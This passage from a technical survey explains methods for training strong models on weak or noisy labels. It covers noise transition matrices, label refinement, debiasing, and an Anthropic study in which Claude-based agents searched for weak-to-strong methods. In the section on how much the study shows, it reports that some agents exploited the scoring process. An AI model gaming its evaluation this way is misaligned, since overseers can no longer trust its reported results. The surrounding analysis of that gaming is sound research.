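A random sample of clean labels is an inefficient way to find such failures. If 5% of the prompts are long, 100 random clean labels will include only about five long prompts. Researchers could instead check 50 long prompts that the filter kept against true answers. If only 18% of the weak labels on long prompts are right, about 41 of the 50 will be wrong, which would make the failure obvious. But researchers would first have to suspect that prompt length matters, and a supervisor's systematic errors may not correlate with any feature people would think to check.

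## Modelling the supervisor's errors, and an automated search over methods

Filtering out a doubtful label also discards any information it carries about the true answer. For example, if a supervisor answers "yes" far too often, its rare "no" is strong evidence that the true answer is "no". Error models use this information by describing how often the supervisor gives each label for each true answer, and then inferring the true answers from the labels.

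### The noise transition matrix

A noise transition matrix $T$ has one row for each true class and one column for each label. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$. One of the supervisors discussed earlier answers "yes" on 95% of the true "yes" examples and 55% of the true "no" examples. With "no" first and "yes" second, its matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.55 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

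Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to train with such a matrix. In forward correction, the student predicts the true answer, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the label. If $p$ is the student's probability that the true answer is "yes", the predicted probability of a "yes" label is

$$0.95\,p + 0.55\,(1-p) = 0.55 + 0.40\,p.$$

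Training compares this number with the actual label. The label is "yes" on 55% of the true "no" examples, where the best fit is $p=0$, and on 95% of the true "yes" examples, where the best fit is $p=1$. The student therefore gets both groups right, unlike a naive student. After training, researchers drop the matrix and use $p$ directly.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$. In this example, the loss for a "no" label becomes 2.375 times the ordinary loss for "no" minus 1.375 times the ordinary loss for "yes". Patrini and colleagues prove that the corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equals the loss on true labels for any prediction. Forward correction has a weaker guarantee, which covers only the best-fitting student, but it did better in their experiments. Backward correction can produce negative losses, and its weights become very large when the rows of the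 matrix are nearly equal.

Both corrections require the matrix. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by training an ordinary model on the noisy labels and looking for "perfect examples", whose true class is certain. If a question is certainly a "no", the model's predicted probability of a "yes" label is the error rate for that class. Later researchers call such examples anchor points. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) assumes such examples exist, because noisy labels alone do not determine the matrix. Patrini and colleagues found that, even with this assumption, estimating the matrix was the bottleneck.

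### Why one matrix misdescribes a weak supervisor

A single matrix treats all examples of a class as equally likely to receive a wrong label. The earlier example of a supervisor that mislabels only the longest 30% of prompts violates this assumption. If both classes are equally common among long and short prompts, its matrix has 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, and forward correction predicts a "yes" label with probability $0.3+0.4p$, where $p$ is the student's probability that the true answer is "yes". On a long prompt whose true answer is "yes", the label is always "no", so the best fit is $p=0$. The student gets every long prompt wrong, just as it would without the correction.

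The same thing happens whenever the two classes have the same error rate $\eta$ below one half. The predicted probability of a "yes" label is then $\eta+(1-2\eta)p$, which is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is. If the student is flexible enough to fit each group of similar questions separately, the correction changes its confidence but none of its answers. A single matrix can therefore help mainly when the supervisor favours one class, which was probably rare in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

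Two studies computed noise matrices from true labels instead of estimating them, so bad estimates cannot explain their poor results. Zhu and colleagues did this in one of their two noise-matrix methods for BERT. Like their other methods, it hardly helped with the keyword rules' errors. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), a benchmark of real labelling errors in a dataset of small crustaceans, also reports poor performance with the true matrix and suggests that class-dependent noise is too simple a model of the errors.

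A more recent method, CANOLA (*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, 2026), first trains a model through the matrix, then blends the model's predictions with the observed labels. If the matrix misses a pattern in the errors, the model can learn that pattern, and the blended labels will preserve it.

### Error rates that vary with the input

The obvious remedy is a matrix $T(x)$ that changes with the input. It allows the same label to mean different things on different questions.

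Suppose that a strong model, before taking the weak label into account, gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The supervisor answers "no". On questions of this kind, it answers "no" to 80% of those whose true answer is "no". If it also answers "no" to 40% of those whose true answer is "yes", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{label "no"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.82.$$

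If the supervisor answers "no" to only 5% of the true "yes" questions, the probability falls to 0.36. The best response is to overrule the supervisor in the first case and accept its label in the second.

The result therefore depends on the error rate for this kind of question, which weak labels alone do not determine. Suppose 44% of the labels on such questions are "no". The table assumes that the supervisor still answers "no" to 80% of the questions whose true answer is "no", and shows the results for three different priors.

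| Prior share of true "yes" | "No" labels among true "yes" questions | Probability of "yes" after a "no" label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.09 |

All three rows predict exactly 44% "no" labels. More weak labels would measure the 44% more precisely but would not help choose between the rows. Without clean labels, the choice depends on the prior, which illustrates the identifiability argument numerically. A few clean labels would show which row is right. Among 50 of these questions labelled "no", the true answer would be "yes" for about 41 if the top row were right, and for about 14 if the middle row were.

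Estimating an input-dependent matrix therefore requires further assumptions, as *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) points out. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020), for example, assumes that inputs share parts. It builds the matrix for each input as a weighted mixture of a few matrices, one for each part, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. But fitting those matrices still requires anchor points.

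Another approach is to compare several labellers. *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model, which gives each labeller its own confusion matrix and treats the true labels as unknown. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices from those labels.

For a yes-or-no task, this model has two unknown error rates per labeller, plus the share of true "yes" answers. Two labellers give five unknowns but only three independent frequencies, because the frequencies of the four possible label pairs must add up to 100%. Three labellers give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. The count assumes that the labellers err independently once the true class is known. Weak-to-strong training usually has one supervisor, so the strong model's own answers have to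 replace the missing labels, and those answers may share some of the supervisor's errors.

### Label refinement

Label refinement relies on the strong model even more. The weak labels indicate which task to perform, and the strong model supplies the answers. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, proceed as follows:

1. Put several weakly labelled questions into a prompt as worked examples.
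2. Add a new question and let the strong model answer it without any fine-tuning.
3. Repeat this for the other training questions, then fine-tune the strong model on its own answers.

One experiment used small models to teach a larger one to talk like a pirate. In one example, Falcon-7B answered in the right style but named the wrong actor for a film role. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with other pirate-style answers in its prompt, kept the style and named the right actor.

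The theory behind the method treats a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", such as personas or ways of solving a problem. The supervisor uses the right concept but carries it out inaccurately. Naive fine-tuning then has a persistent error: staying close to the weak labels preserves the supervisor's bias, and staying close to the pretrained model preserves the wrong mixture of concepts. For refinement, Somerstep and colleagues prove that the student's excess risk is at most of the order of

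$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n} + \sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-m\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of refined labels, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary noise in the answers. The pretrained model gives concept $k$ the weight $\alpha_k$, and $k^*$ is the correct concept. Each of the $m$ examples in the prompt contributes an amount $\rho$ to identifying $k^*$. For a biased supervisor, $\rho$ is proportional to the square of the overlap between its version of the concept and the correct one, so halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed for the same effect.

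The proof assumes that the supervisor's version of the right concept does not overlap with any other concept. This excludes an important kind of systematic error. If the supervisor's errors reflect a common misconception that the strong model has a concept for, the examples in the prompt may lead the strong model to reproduce the misconception.

In the persona experiment, GPT-4o graded the students' answers for content and style on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average scores on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The ranges cover four supervisors. One alternative passed the labels through GPT-3.5-Turbo as an intermediate student. The other trained on both the weak and the strong model's answers to each question. It was a substitute for the confidence loss, which the researchers could not apply to OpenAI's models.

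| Training | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.07 to 7.58 | 5.70 to 7.99 |
| Intermediate student | 2.88 to 5.29 | 4.49 to 8.47 |
| Weak and strong answers together | 6.14 to 7.92 | 2.38 to 5.65 |

Refinement was the only one of these methods that usually kept the content accurate and also taught the style. On the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, naive fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate, while fine-tuning on refined labels made it more accurate. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement did better than naive fine-tuning but gained little over the original model.

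A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), allows a more general mismatch between the supervisor and the strong model, and proves that refined labels then keep an error that more data cannot remove. Given a prompt, the strong model usually still puts some weight on the wrong concepts. If that weight is 10%, about one refined label in ten comes from a wrong concept, however many labels there are. The strong model also lacks information about how this particular supervisor's answers differ from correct ones, so it may infer the wrong concept from them.

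The follow-up also describes an idealised procedure without this error. The procedure separates both the strong model's answers and the weak labels into concepts, then matches the two sets. The student learns the strong model's version of whichever concept the weak labels favour. In a small test with one desirable and one undesirable persona, the researchers clustered the strong model's answers and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak data. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy. Matching works only if each of the supervisor's concepts resembles its correct counterpart more than any other. The researchers also doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

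### Anthropic's automated search

In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues let AI agents invent methods, run the experiments and improve on the results, whereas researchers usually test a few methods chosen in advance. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base. These models were small enough to fine-tune in under two hours but differed substantially in ability.

The agents worked on chat preferences, where the student predicts which of two responses people prefer. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test added questions from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues kept two other tasks for later, one on judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct and one on judging whether computer programs are correct.

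The human baseline was the PGR of 0.23 mentioned earlier, the best that two of the researchers reached in seven days with four earlier methods:

- naive fine-tuning on all the weak labels
- fine-tuning on only the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own predictions
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

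Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel. Each had its own computing environment, which contained no true labels, and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents exchanged findings and code on a shared forum, and a remote server returned the PGR for any predictions they submitted. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

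Agents were less effective without starting directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that these agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow also made agents less effective, because they could no longer test an uncertain idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

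### The EM posterior method

One of the agents' methods is an input-dependent error model. It reached a PGR of 0.78 and works in six steps:

1. The strong model, before any fine-tuning, compares the two responses under several prompts and in both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six margins, each the log-probability of choosing response A minus that of choosing B. Their average provides the prior.
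2. For each example, the method records four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the strong model and the supervisor favour the same response.
3. It fits two error rates that depend on these features. One is the chance that the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and the other is the chance that it chooses A when B is better.
4. Bayes' rule combines the prior, the weak label and the fitted error rates into a probability that A is better.
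5. The method adjusts these probabilities so that they are sharper where they are confident and softer where they are uncertain, and fine-tunes the student on them.
6. It repeats the calculation twice, with the student's predictions in place of the original model's.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the prior probability that A is better, and let $t(x)$ and $f(x)$ be the two error-model rates in step 3. The predicted chance that the supervisor chooses A is

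$$\pi(x)\,t(x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,f(x),$$

which is forward correction with a matrix that varies with the input. The method chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable. No true labels enter the calculation, so the prior has to determine which combination of error rates is right, as in the table of three priors above.

This approach can correct systematic errors, but the result depends on the strong model's prior. Suppose that A is the better response on a set of long prompts and the supervisor always chooses B. If the features distinguish these prompts from the rest, the best-fitting error model has the supervisor choosing B on them whichever response is better. The labels then carry no information, so the posterior equals the prior. The approach therefore corrects all of these labels if the strong model gives A a probability of 0.9, but keeps them all if it gives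 A a probability of 0.1.

The four features do not include prompt length or anything else about the content, so the method can detect such a group only through the two models' confidence and disagreement. The agreement feature also uses the same weak label whose probability the error model predicts. The fitted rates are therefore better understood as a useful heuristic than a strict probability model.

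### The other methods

Wen and colleagues describe four more of the agents' methods. Each resembles an older way of handling noisy labels, but most also use information from the strong model.

| Method | PGR | Related older idea | Source of additional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency-weighted resampling with evolution strategies | 0.93 | importance weighting | strong model's activations and consistency |
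| EM posterior | 0.78 | Dawid and Skene's error model | strong model's answers before fine-tuning |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | filtering by similar examples | strong model's representations |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | confidence filtering | supervisor's confidence |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 0.62 | label smoothing and relabelling | student's predictions and training loss |

Consistency-weighted resampling first fits a probe to the strong model's activations, without labels, to find a direction that gives opposite answers when the two responses are swapped. The probe needs the weak labels only to determine which end of this direction means "better". If the probe and the supervisor agree on an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidences; otherwise it is close to zero. The student then trains for one pass on a sample drawn according to these weights. *A Short Survey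 on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the older version of this idea, which gives less weight to examples whose labels are probably wrong.

Evolution strategies then refine the student without gradients. The method makes random changes to the student's weights, tests each change and its opposite on 200 unlabelled examples, and moves towards whichever scores better. The score rewards predictions that are confident and reverse when the responses swap places, so a student that always favours the first response scores poorly. But a student that gets every question wrong scores exactly as well as one that gets every question right, so this stage can't detect consistent errors. It relies on the first stage to have made the student's answers mostly correct.

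The final prediction averages the outputs of 16 students, each of which judges the responses in both orders. This kind of averaging often improves models trained on true labels too. Unless the ceiling model was also averaged this way, part of the PGR of 0.93 may come from the general benefit of averaging rather than from better use of weak labels.

The term "overlap density" comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), which argues that students learn most from examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, like the mixed inputs in Oh and colleagues' theory. The agents' method selects such examples only indirectly. It gives higher scores to examples whose weak labels can be predicted from the strong model's representation, whose neighbours have the same label, that lie in a dense region, and on which the supervisor is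 moderately confident, ideally at about 0.89. The student trains on the highest-scoring half, with equal numbers from each class.

A systematic error can pass all four checks. If the supervisor mislabels every long prompt, and the strong model's representation reflects length, the wrong labels are predictable and match those of neighbouring examples. EleutherAI found that filtering by probes and neighbours did worse than ordinary training, so the PGR of 0.75 is surprising. The agents' filter discarded half of the examples, whereas EleutherAI typically removed about a tenth. The models and the task also differed, and nobody has tested which difference explains the result.

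The confidence curriculum trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident. It then trains for three passes on all the examples, at half the learning rate. This avoids a drawback of confidence filtering, which permanently removes hard examples.

Adaptive label smoothing splits the data in two, trains a model on each half and uses it to relabel the other half. It then trains another model on the new labels and measures how far the loss on each example falls during training. Where the loss falls least, the method moves the label towards 0.5, so a label of 0.9 that moves halfway becomes 0.7. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls blending observed labels with a model's predictions "label refurbishment", whereas the agents' version blends the model's predictions with an uninformative 0.5. Like small-loss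 selection, it treats labels that the student can learn as trustworthy, so it leaves easily learned errors almost untouched.

### How much the result shows

A rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 is far larger than any gain from a change of loss or filter on a comparable task. But the agents could score their methods an unlimited number of times, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. If 100 equally good submissions had PGRs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would be about 0.13 above the average by luck. That is too small to explain the result, although agents that adjust their methods after every score can fit a test set more closely than random variation would. Some agents also exploited the scoring process, and Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it detected.

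The transfer tests are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from chat preferences to mathematics and code, changing only the methods' settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method, which relies heavily on the strong model's own predictions, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The best method's gains are therefore unlikely to come only from overfitting to one test set. However, Wen and colleagues may have used true labels to choose the new settings for each task, and those labels would not be available in the situation these experiments represent.

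The EM posterior method was less successful at larger scale, when Wen and colleagues applied it to helpfulness preferences with Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the strong model's margins being too weak to correct many labels.

The earlier example shows why weak margins matter. A prior of 0.9 gave a probability of 0.82 for "yes", so the method overruled the supervisor's "no". If the prior is 0.55 and the error rates are the same, the probability is only 0.38 and the supervisor's label stands. In the trial, Sonnet 4 made only a single-token choice between A and B, and Wen and colleagues think that letting the model reason first might produce a stronger prior. They tested only one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences and was not the best,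 so its failure to transfer is only weak evidence about the others.

These results suggest that naive fine-tuning leaves much of a strong model's knowledge unused, at least for this pair of models. They are less clear as evidence about systematic errors. The EM posterior method and consistency-weighted resampling both use the strong model to decide which labels to distrust, so we would expect them to succeed if the supervisor's errors were systematic and the strong model did not share them. But unsupervised elicitation also relied on the strong model's knowledge and did no better than 0.23. The agents may have found better ways to extract that knowledge, or combining it with weak labels may have been essential.

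The confidence curriculum reached a PGR of 0.68 using the same weak labels as naive fine-tuning and no predictions from the strong model. If this result holds on new data, much of the shortfall in naive fine-tuning came from the order of the examples and the training schedule. The result could also reflect settings chosen with the help of the test set. Measuring how often each student repeated its supervisor's errors would help separate these explanations, as would giving naive fine-tuning the same number of passes and learning rates as the curriculum.

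### Follow-up work since April 2026

No independent replication of the search appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), comes partly from the same researchers and studies a different problem, with no weak supervisor. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy.

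The design does address the main weakness of the April study. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, never saw the test examples, and did not know that another benchmark existed. On that hidden benchmark, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues still warn that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is.

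They also found that agents optimising a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised. The agents in the April study used a single chat-preference score to improve their methods, although it covered several datasets, so an independent test of the five weak-to-strong methods is more important. Wen and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could fix each method and its settings in advance, give the ceiling model the same averaging, and score every student once on new questions.

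## Debiasing methods and their conflict with noise handling

Many methods for noisy labels treat a label as suspect if it contradicts what a model has already learned. Debiasing methods usually give such labels more influence, because they may be the only evidence that the model has learned the wrong thing.

A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photos that a classifier has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training photos, so a classifier can do well by using the background. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) lists the number of photos in each group, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

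| Bird and background | Training photos | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6 |

The classifier has an average accuracy of 97.3%, but it relies partly on the background, so it does much worse on the exceptions, photos where the bird and background do not match.

### Known and unknown bias

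If researchers know that the background is misleading, they can record it for every photo and sort the photos into the four groups above. Reweighting then gives each group the same total weight, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. In the reweighted data, the background no longer predicts the label.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses the same group labels but trains on whichever group currently has the highest average loss. With $n_g$ examples in group $g$ and loss $L_i$ on example $i$, it minimises

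$$\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i.$$

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.6% to 91.4%.

Burns and colleagues point out that most debiasing research deals with known biases, whereas the bias in weak-to-strong training is unknown. Researchers cannot sort examples by a misleading feature they have not identified. Burns and colleagues cite retraining on high-loss groups as one way to find and reduce unknown biases, but do not report trying it.

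### Retraining on a first model's errors

Just Train Twice is a simple method of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on all the data, repeating each of the collected examples several times.

The method relies on a briefly trained model learning the easy, misleading pattern, so that its errors are mostly exceptions to that pattern. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training data. About half of the errors were waterbirds on water, which fit the pattern. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues think the model misclassified them because waterbirds are rare in the data. Leaving these errors out lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, so the method was also correcting an imbalance between the classes.

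Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains two models at the same time. The first uses generalized cross-entropy, whose low weight on labels that the model finds improbable keeps it attached to the easy pattern. The second model gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{L_b}{L_b + L_d},$$

where $L_b$ is the biased model's cross-entropy on the label and $L_d$ is the second model's. Suppose the second model is undecided and gives the label a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.13. If the biased model gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.77.

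Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared these methods on two image and two text datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kind of bird | background | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, hair colour | gender | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
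| MultiNLI, logical relation of two sentences | negation words | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | mention of a demographic group | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Without group labels for the training data, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but the researchers chose its settings using group labels on a validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5% with Just Train Twice and 44.1% with Learning from Failure, both lower than with ordinary training. A validation set of only 119 photos was enough on Waterbirds, but those photos needed correct labels, and the researchers had to know that the background mattered.

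### Product-of-experts training

Product-of-experts training changes how the model's predictions enter the loss. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias model that can use only the misleading feature, and then freeze it. If the bias model gives class $c$ the probability $b_c$ and the main model gives it $p_c$, the combined prediction is

$$\hat p_c = \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}.$$

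Training compares $\hat p$ with the label but updates only the main model. Afterwards, researchers remove the bias model and use $p$ alone.

Suppose that the bias model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 whenever the background is water, and that the main model is still undecided. The table shows the probability of the label under the combined prediction and the size of the gradient with respect to the main model's raw score.

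| Photo and label | Main model | Bias model | Combined | Ordinary gradient | Product gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The main model learns little from the waterbird, because the background already predicts its label. It learns 19 times as much from the landbird. To raise the combined probability of "landbird" to 0.9, the main model has to give "landbird" a probability of 0.994 by itself, so it needs strong evidence from the bird.

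The formula's justification assumes that, once the true class is known, the misleading feature is independent of the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false by adding a marker that indicated when the bias model was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias model's predictions on those examples. It gave the class the bias favoured an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias model on each example largely removed the problem.

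In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) extended the method to unknown biases by using a small language model as the bias model. They reasoned that a model with little capacity will mostly learn superficial patterns. Their small model had 4 million parameters and their main model, BERT, had 110 million. They trained both on MultiNLI, where the second sentence often follows from the first if the two share many words. On test pairs where this clue gives the wrong answer, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4%. On pairs where the clue gives the right answer, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and on MultiNLI itself it fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

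This looks much like weak-to-strong training, since a large model learns with the help of a small one. But Sanh and colleagues had correct labels, which they used to recognise the small model's errors.

### The conflict over high-loss examples

Noise handling and debiasing treat high-loss examples in opposite ways. Suppose that 1,000 photos include 50 exceptions, whose backgrounds don't match their true class, and that 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random. A model that classifies by background will have high loss on 140 of the labels.

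| Photos | Number | Loss | Small-loss selection | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching background, right label | 855 | low | keeps | counts once |
| Matching background, wrong label | 95 | high | discards | repeats |
| Exception, right label | 45 | high | discards | repeats |
| Exception, wrong label | 5 | low | keeps | counts once |

Discarding the 140 high-loss labels raises label accuracy from 90% to 99.4%. But the background predicts every remaining label, so a classifier that ignores the bird fits the data perfectly.

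Repeating the 140 high-loss labels can help. Before repetition, a classifier that relies on the bird agrees with 90% of the labels, and one that relies on the background agrees with 86%. If each high-loss label appears five times, the figures are 69% and 55%, so the bird classifier's lead grows from 4 points to 14. If each appears twenty times, however, the 95 wrong labels on photos with a matching background have a total weight of 1,900, against 855 for the right labels on such photos. The best-fitting classifier then labels every bird in front of water "landbird" and every bird in front of land "waterbird", and is wrong on 95% of the photos.

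This reversal happens whenever the method repeats the labels more than nine times. There would be no such limit if all the labels were correct, so choosing a safe number of repetitions requires some idea of how many are wrong.

*SelecMix* (2022), which proposes another debiasing method, notes that mislabelled examples are hard to distinguish from exceptions. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) gives an extreme example, using a dataset of handwritten digits in which every image of a given digit has the same colour. When the researchers replaced 1% of the labels at random, Learning from Failure collapsed within a few training steps and never recovered. Only the mislabelled images had labels that didn't match their colour, so the method gave its extra weight to wrong labels. The other debiasing methods in the comparison coped with the errors.

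Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested both families of methods on biased training images with random label errors. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unbiased test sets, for a noise rate of 10%. In the coloured digits and the corrupted photographs, 1% of the training images were exceptions to the bias.

| Method | Coloured digits | Corrupted photographs | Actions | Faces |
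|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.24 | 25.43 | 54.37 | 71.38 |
| Learning from Failure | 29.87 | 24.51 | 53.62 | 54.35 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.24 | 23.75 | 55.67 | 70.18 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 19.52 | 24.96 | 56.39 | 68.45 |
| Co-teaching | 41.89 | 25.14 | 54.99 | 69.28 |
| Ahn and Yun's method | 91.81 | 26.05 | 62.30 | 75.24 |

Neither family of methods was reliable. Just Train Twice helped a great deal on the coloured digits but not on the corrupted photographs or the faces. Ahn and Yun also found that the noise-handling methods removed nearly all the mislabelled examples, along with many of the exceptions.

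Their own method identifies exceptions without using the labels. It trains a deliberately biased model on low-loss examples and measures how uncertain that model is about each image. The model is confident about a landbird on land, even if the label is wrong, but uncertain about a landbird on water. The method samples uncertain images more often, then trains the final model with generalized cross-entropy to limit the effect of wrong labels. Debiasing has to come first because noise handling would otherwise remove the exceptions. The label errors were random, though, so most exceptions were labeled correctly. If a weak supervisor mislabels most exceptions, the same procedure would sample those wrong labels more often.

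### When the labels are wrong where the bias operates

Standard debiasing assumes that the labels are correct and that some feature predicts them misleadingly well. If a weak supervisor relies on the image background, its labels are wrong on the exceptions, such as landbirds on water. If it always relies on the background, it labels all of these birds as waterbirds. No label then contradicts the background, so Just Train Twice has no informative errors to upweight. Clark and colleagues note that reweighting methods need at least a few examples free of the bias.

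A supervisor that follows the background less consistently labels some of the exceptions correctly. Suppose that 1,000 photos include 100 exceptions, where the bird and background don't match. The supervisor labels the other 900 photos correctly, but follows the background on 80 of the exceptions and the bird on 20. A student that goes by the background will have high loss on those 20 correct labels, so small-loss selection discards them and the student keeps the supervisor's error. If researchers instead repeat those 20 photos more than four times, they outweigh the 80 wrong labels, and the best-fitting student gets every photo right.

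Debiasing can therefore correct a systematic error even where most of the labels are wrong. But the same labels could have come from a task in which the background determines the right answer and the supervisor made 20 mistakes. Repeating those 20 labels would then teach the student the mistakes. As in the identifiability argument, the two cases can't be told apart from the weak labels alone. Checking ten of the 20 labels against the truth would usually be enough to distinguish them.

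Product-of-experts training has a further problem if the weak supervisor serves as the bias model. In a yes-or-no task, the combined odds are the student's odds multiplied by the supervisor's odds. A soft label's odds equal the supervisor's, so the best fit is a student with odds of 1 (a probability of 0.5) on every question, which has learned nothing. With hard labels, training still pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer, though less strongly where the supervisor is confident.

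Researchers could instead train a separate small model on the weak labels to serve as the bias model. The student would then learn most from the weak labels that the small model fails to predict, which helps only if those labels are mostly right.

Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Liu, Dong and Lei do not report testing Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure or product-of-experts training on a weak supervisor's labels. The case for or against using these methods in weak-to-strong training therefore depends on arguments and on experiments with other kinds of labels.

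### The product confidence loss

Burns and colleagues did try a loss that multiplies the two models' probabilities, but it works differently from product-of-experts training. In product-of-experts training, the product is the prediction, and training compares it with a correct label. In the product confidence loss, the product is the label, and training compares the student's own prediction with it. If $w$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $p$ is the student's, the new label is

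$$q = \frac{wp}{wp+(1-w)(1-p)}.$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between $q$ and $p$, with $q$ held fixed at each step. In preliminary experiments, this loss consistently beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Using the geometric mean of the two probabilities instead of their product did not help.

The formula may explain why. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3, the new label is 0.63. Once the student reaches 0.63, the label becomes 0.87. As long as the supervisor's probability for "yes" is above 0.5, the label $q$ is always higher than the student's probability $p$, so repeated training on the question eventually makes the student confident in the supervisor's answer. By contrast, in the earlier example with the same probabilities, the main confidence loss left the student's answer at "no".

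A confident student does resist for longer. At $p=0.05$, the gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.75 under ordinary cross-entropy. The product confidence loss therefore discounts labels that the student contradicts, like a robust loss, whereas product-of-experts training emphasises labels that the bias model contradicts. Unlike Burns and colleagues' main loss, this loss doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, which they see as an advantage because it might be adaptable to tasks where the model generates text.

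### Weak-to-strong training with spurious correlations

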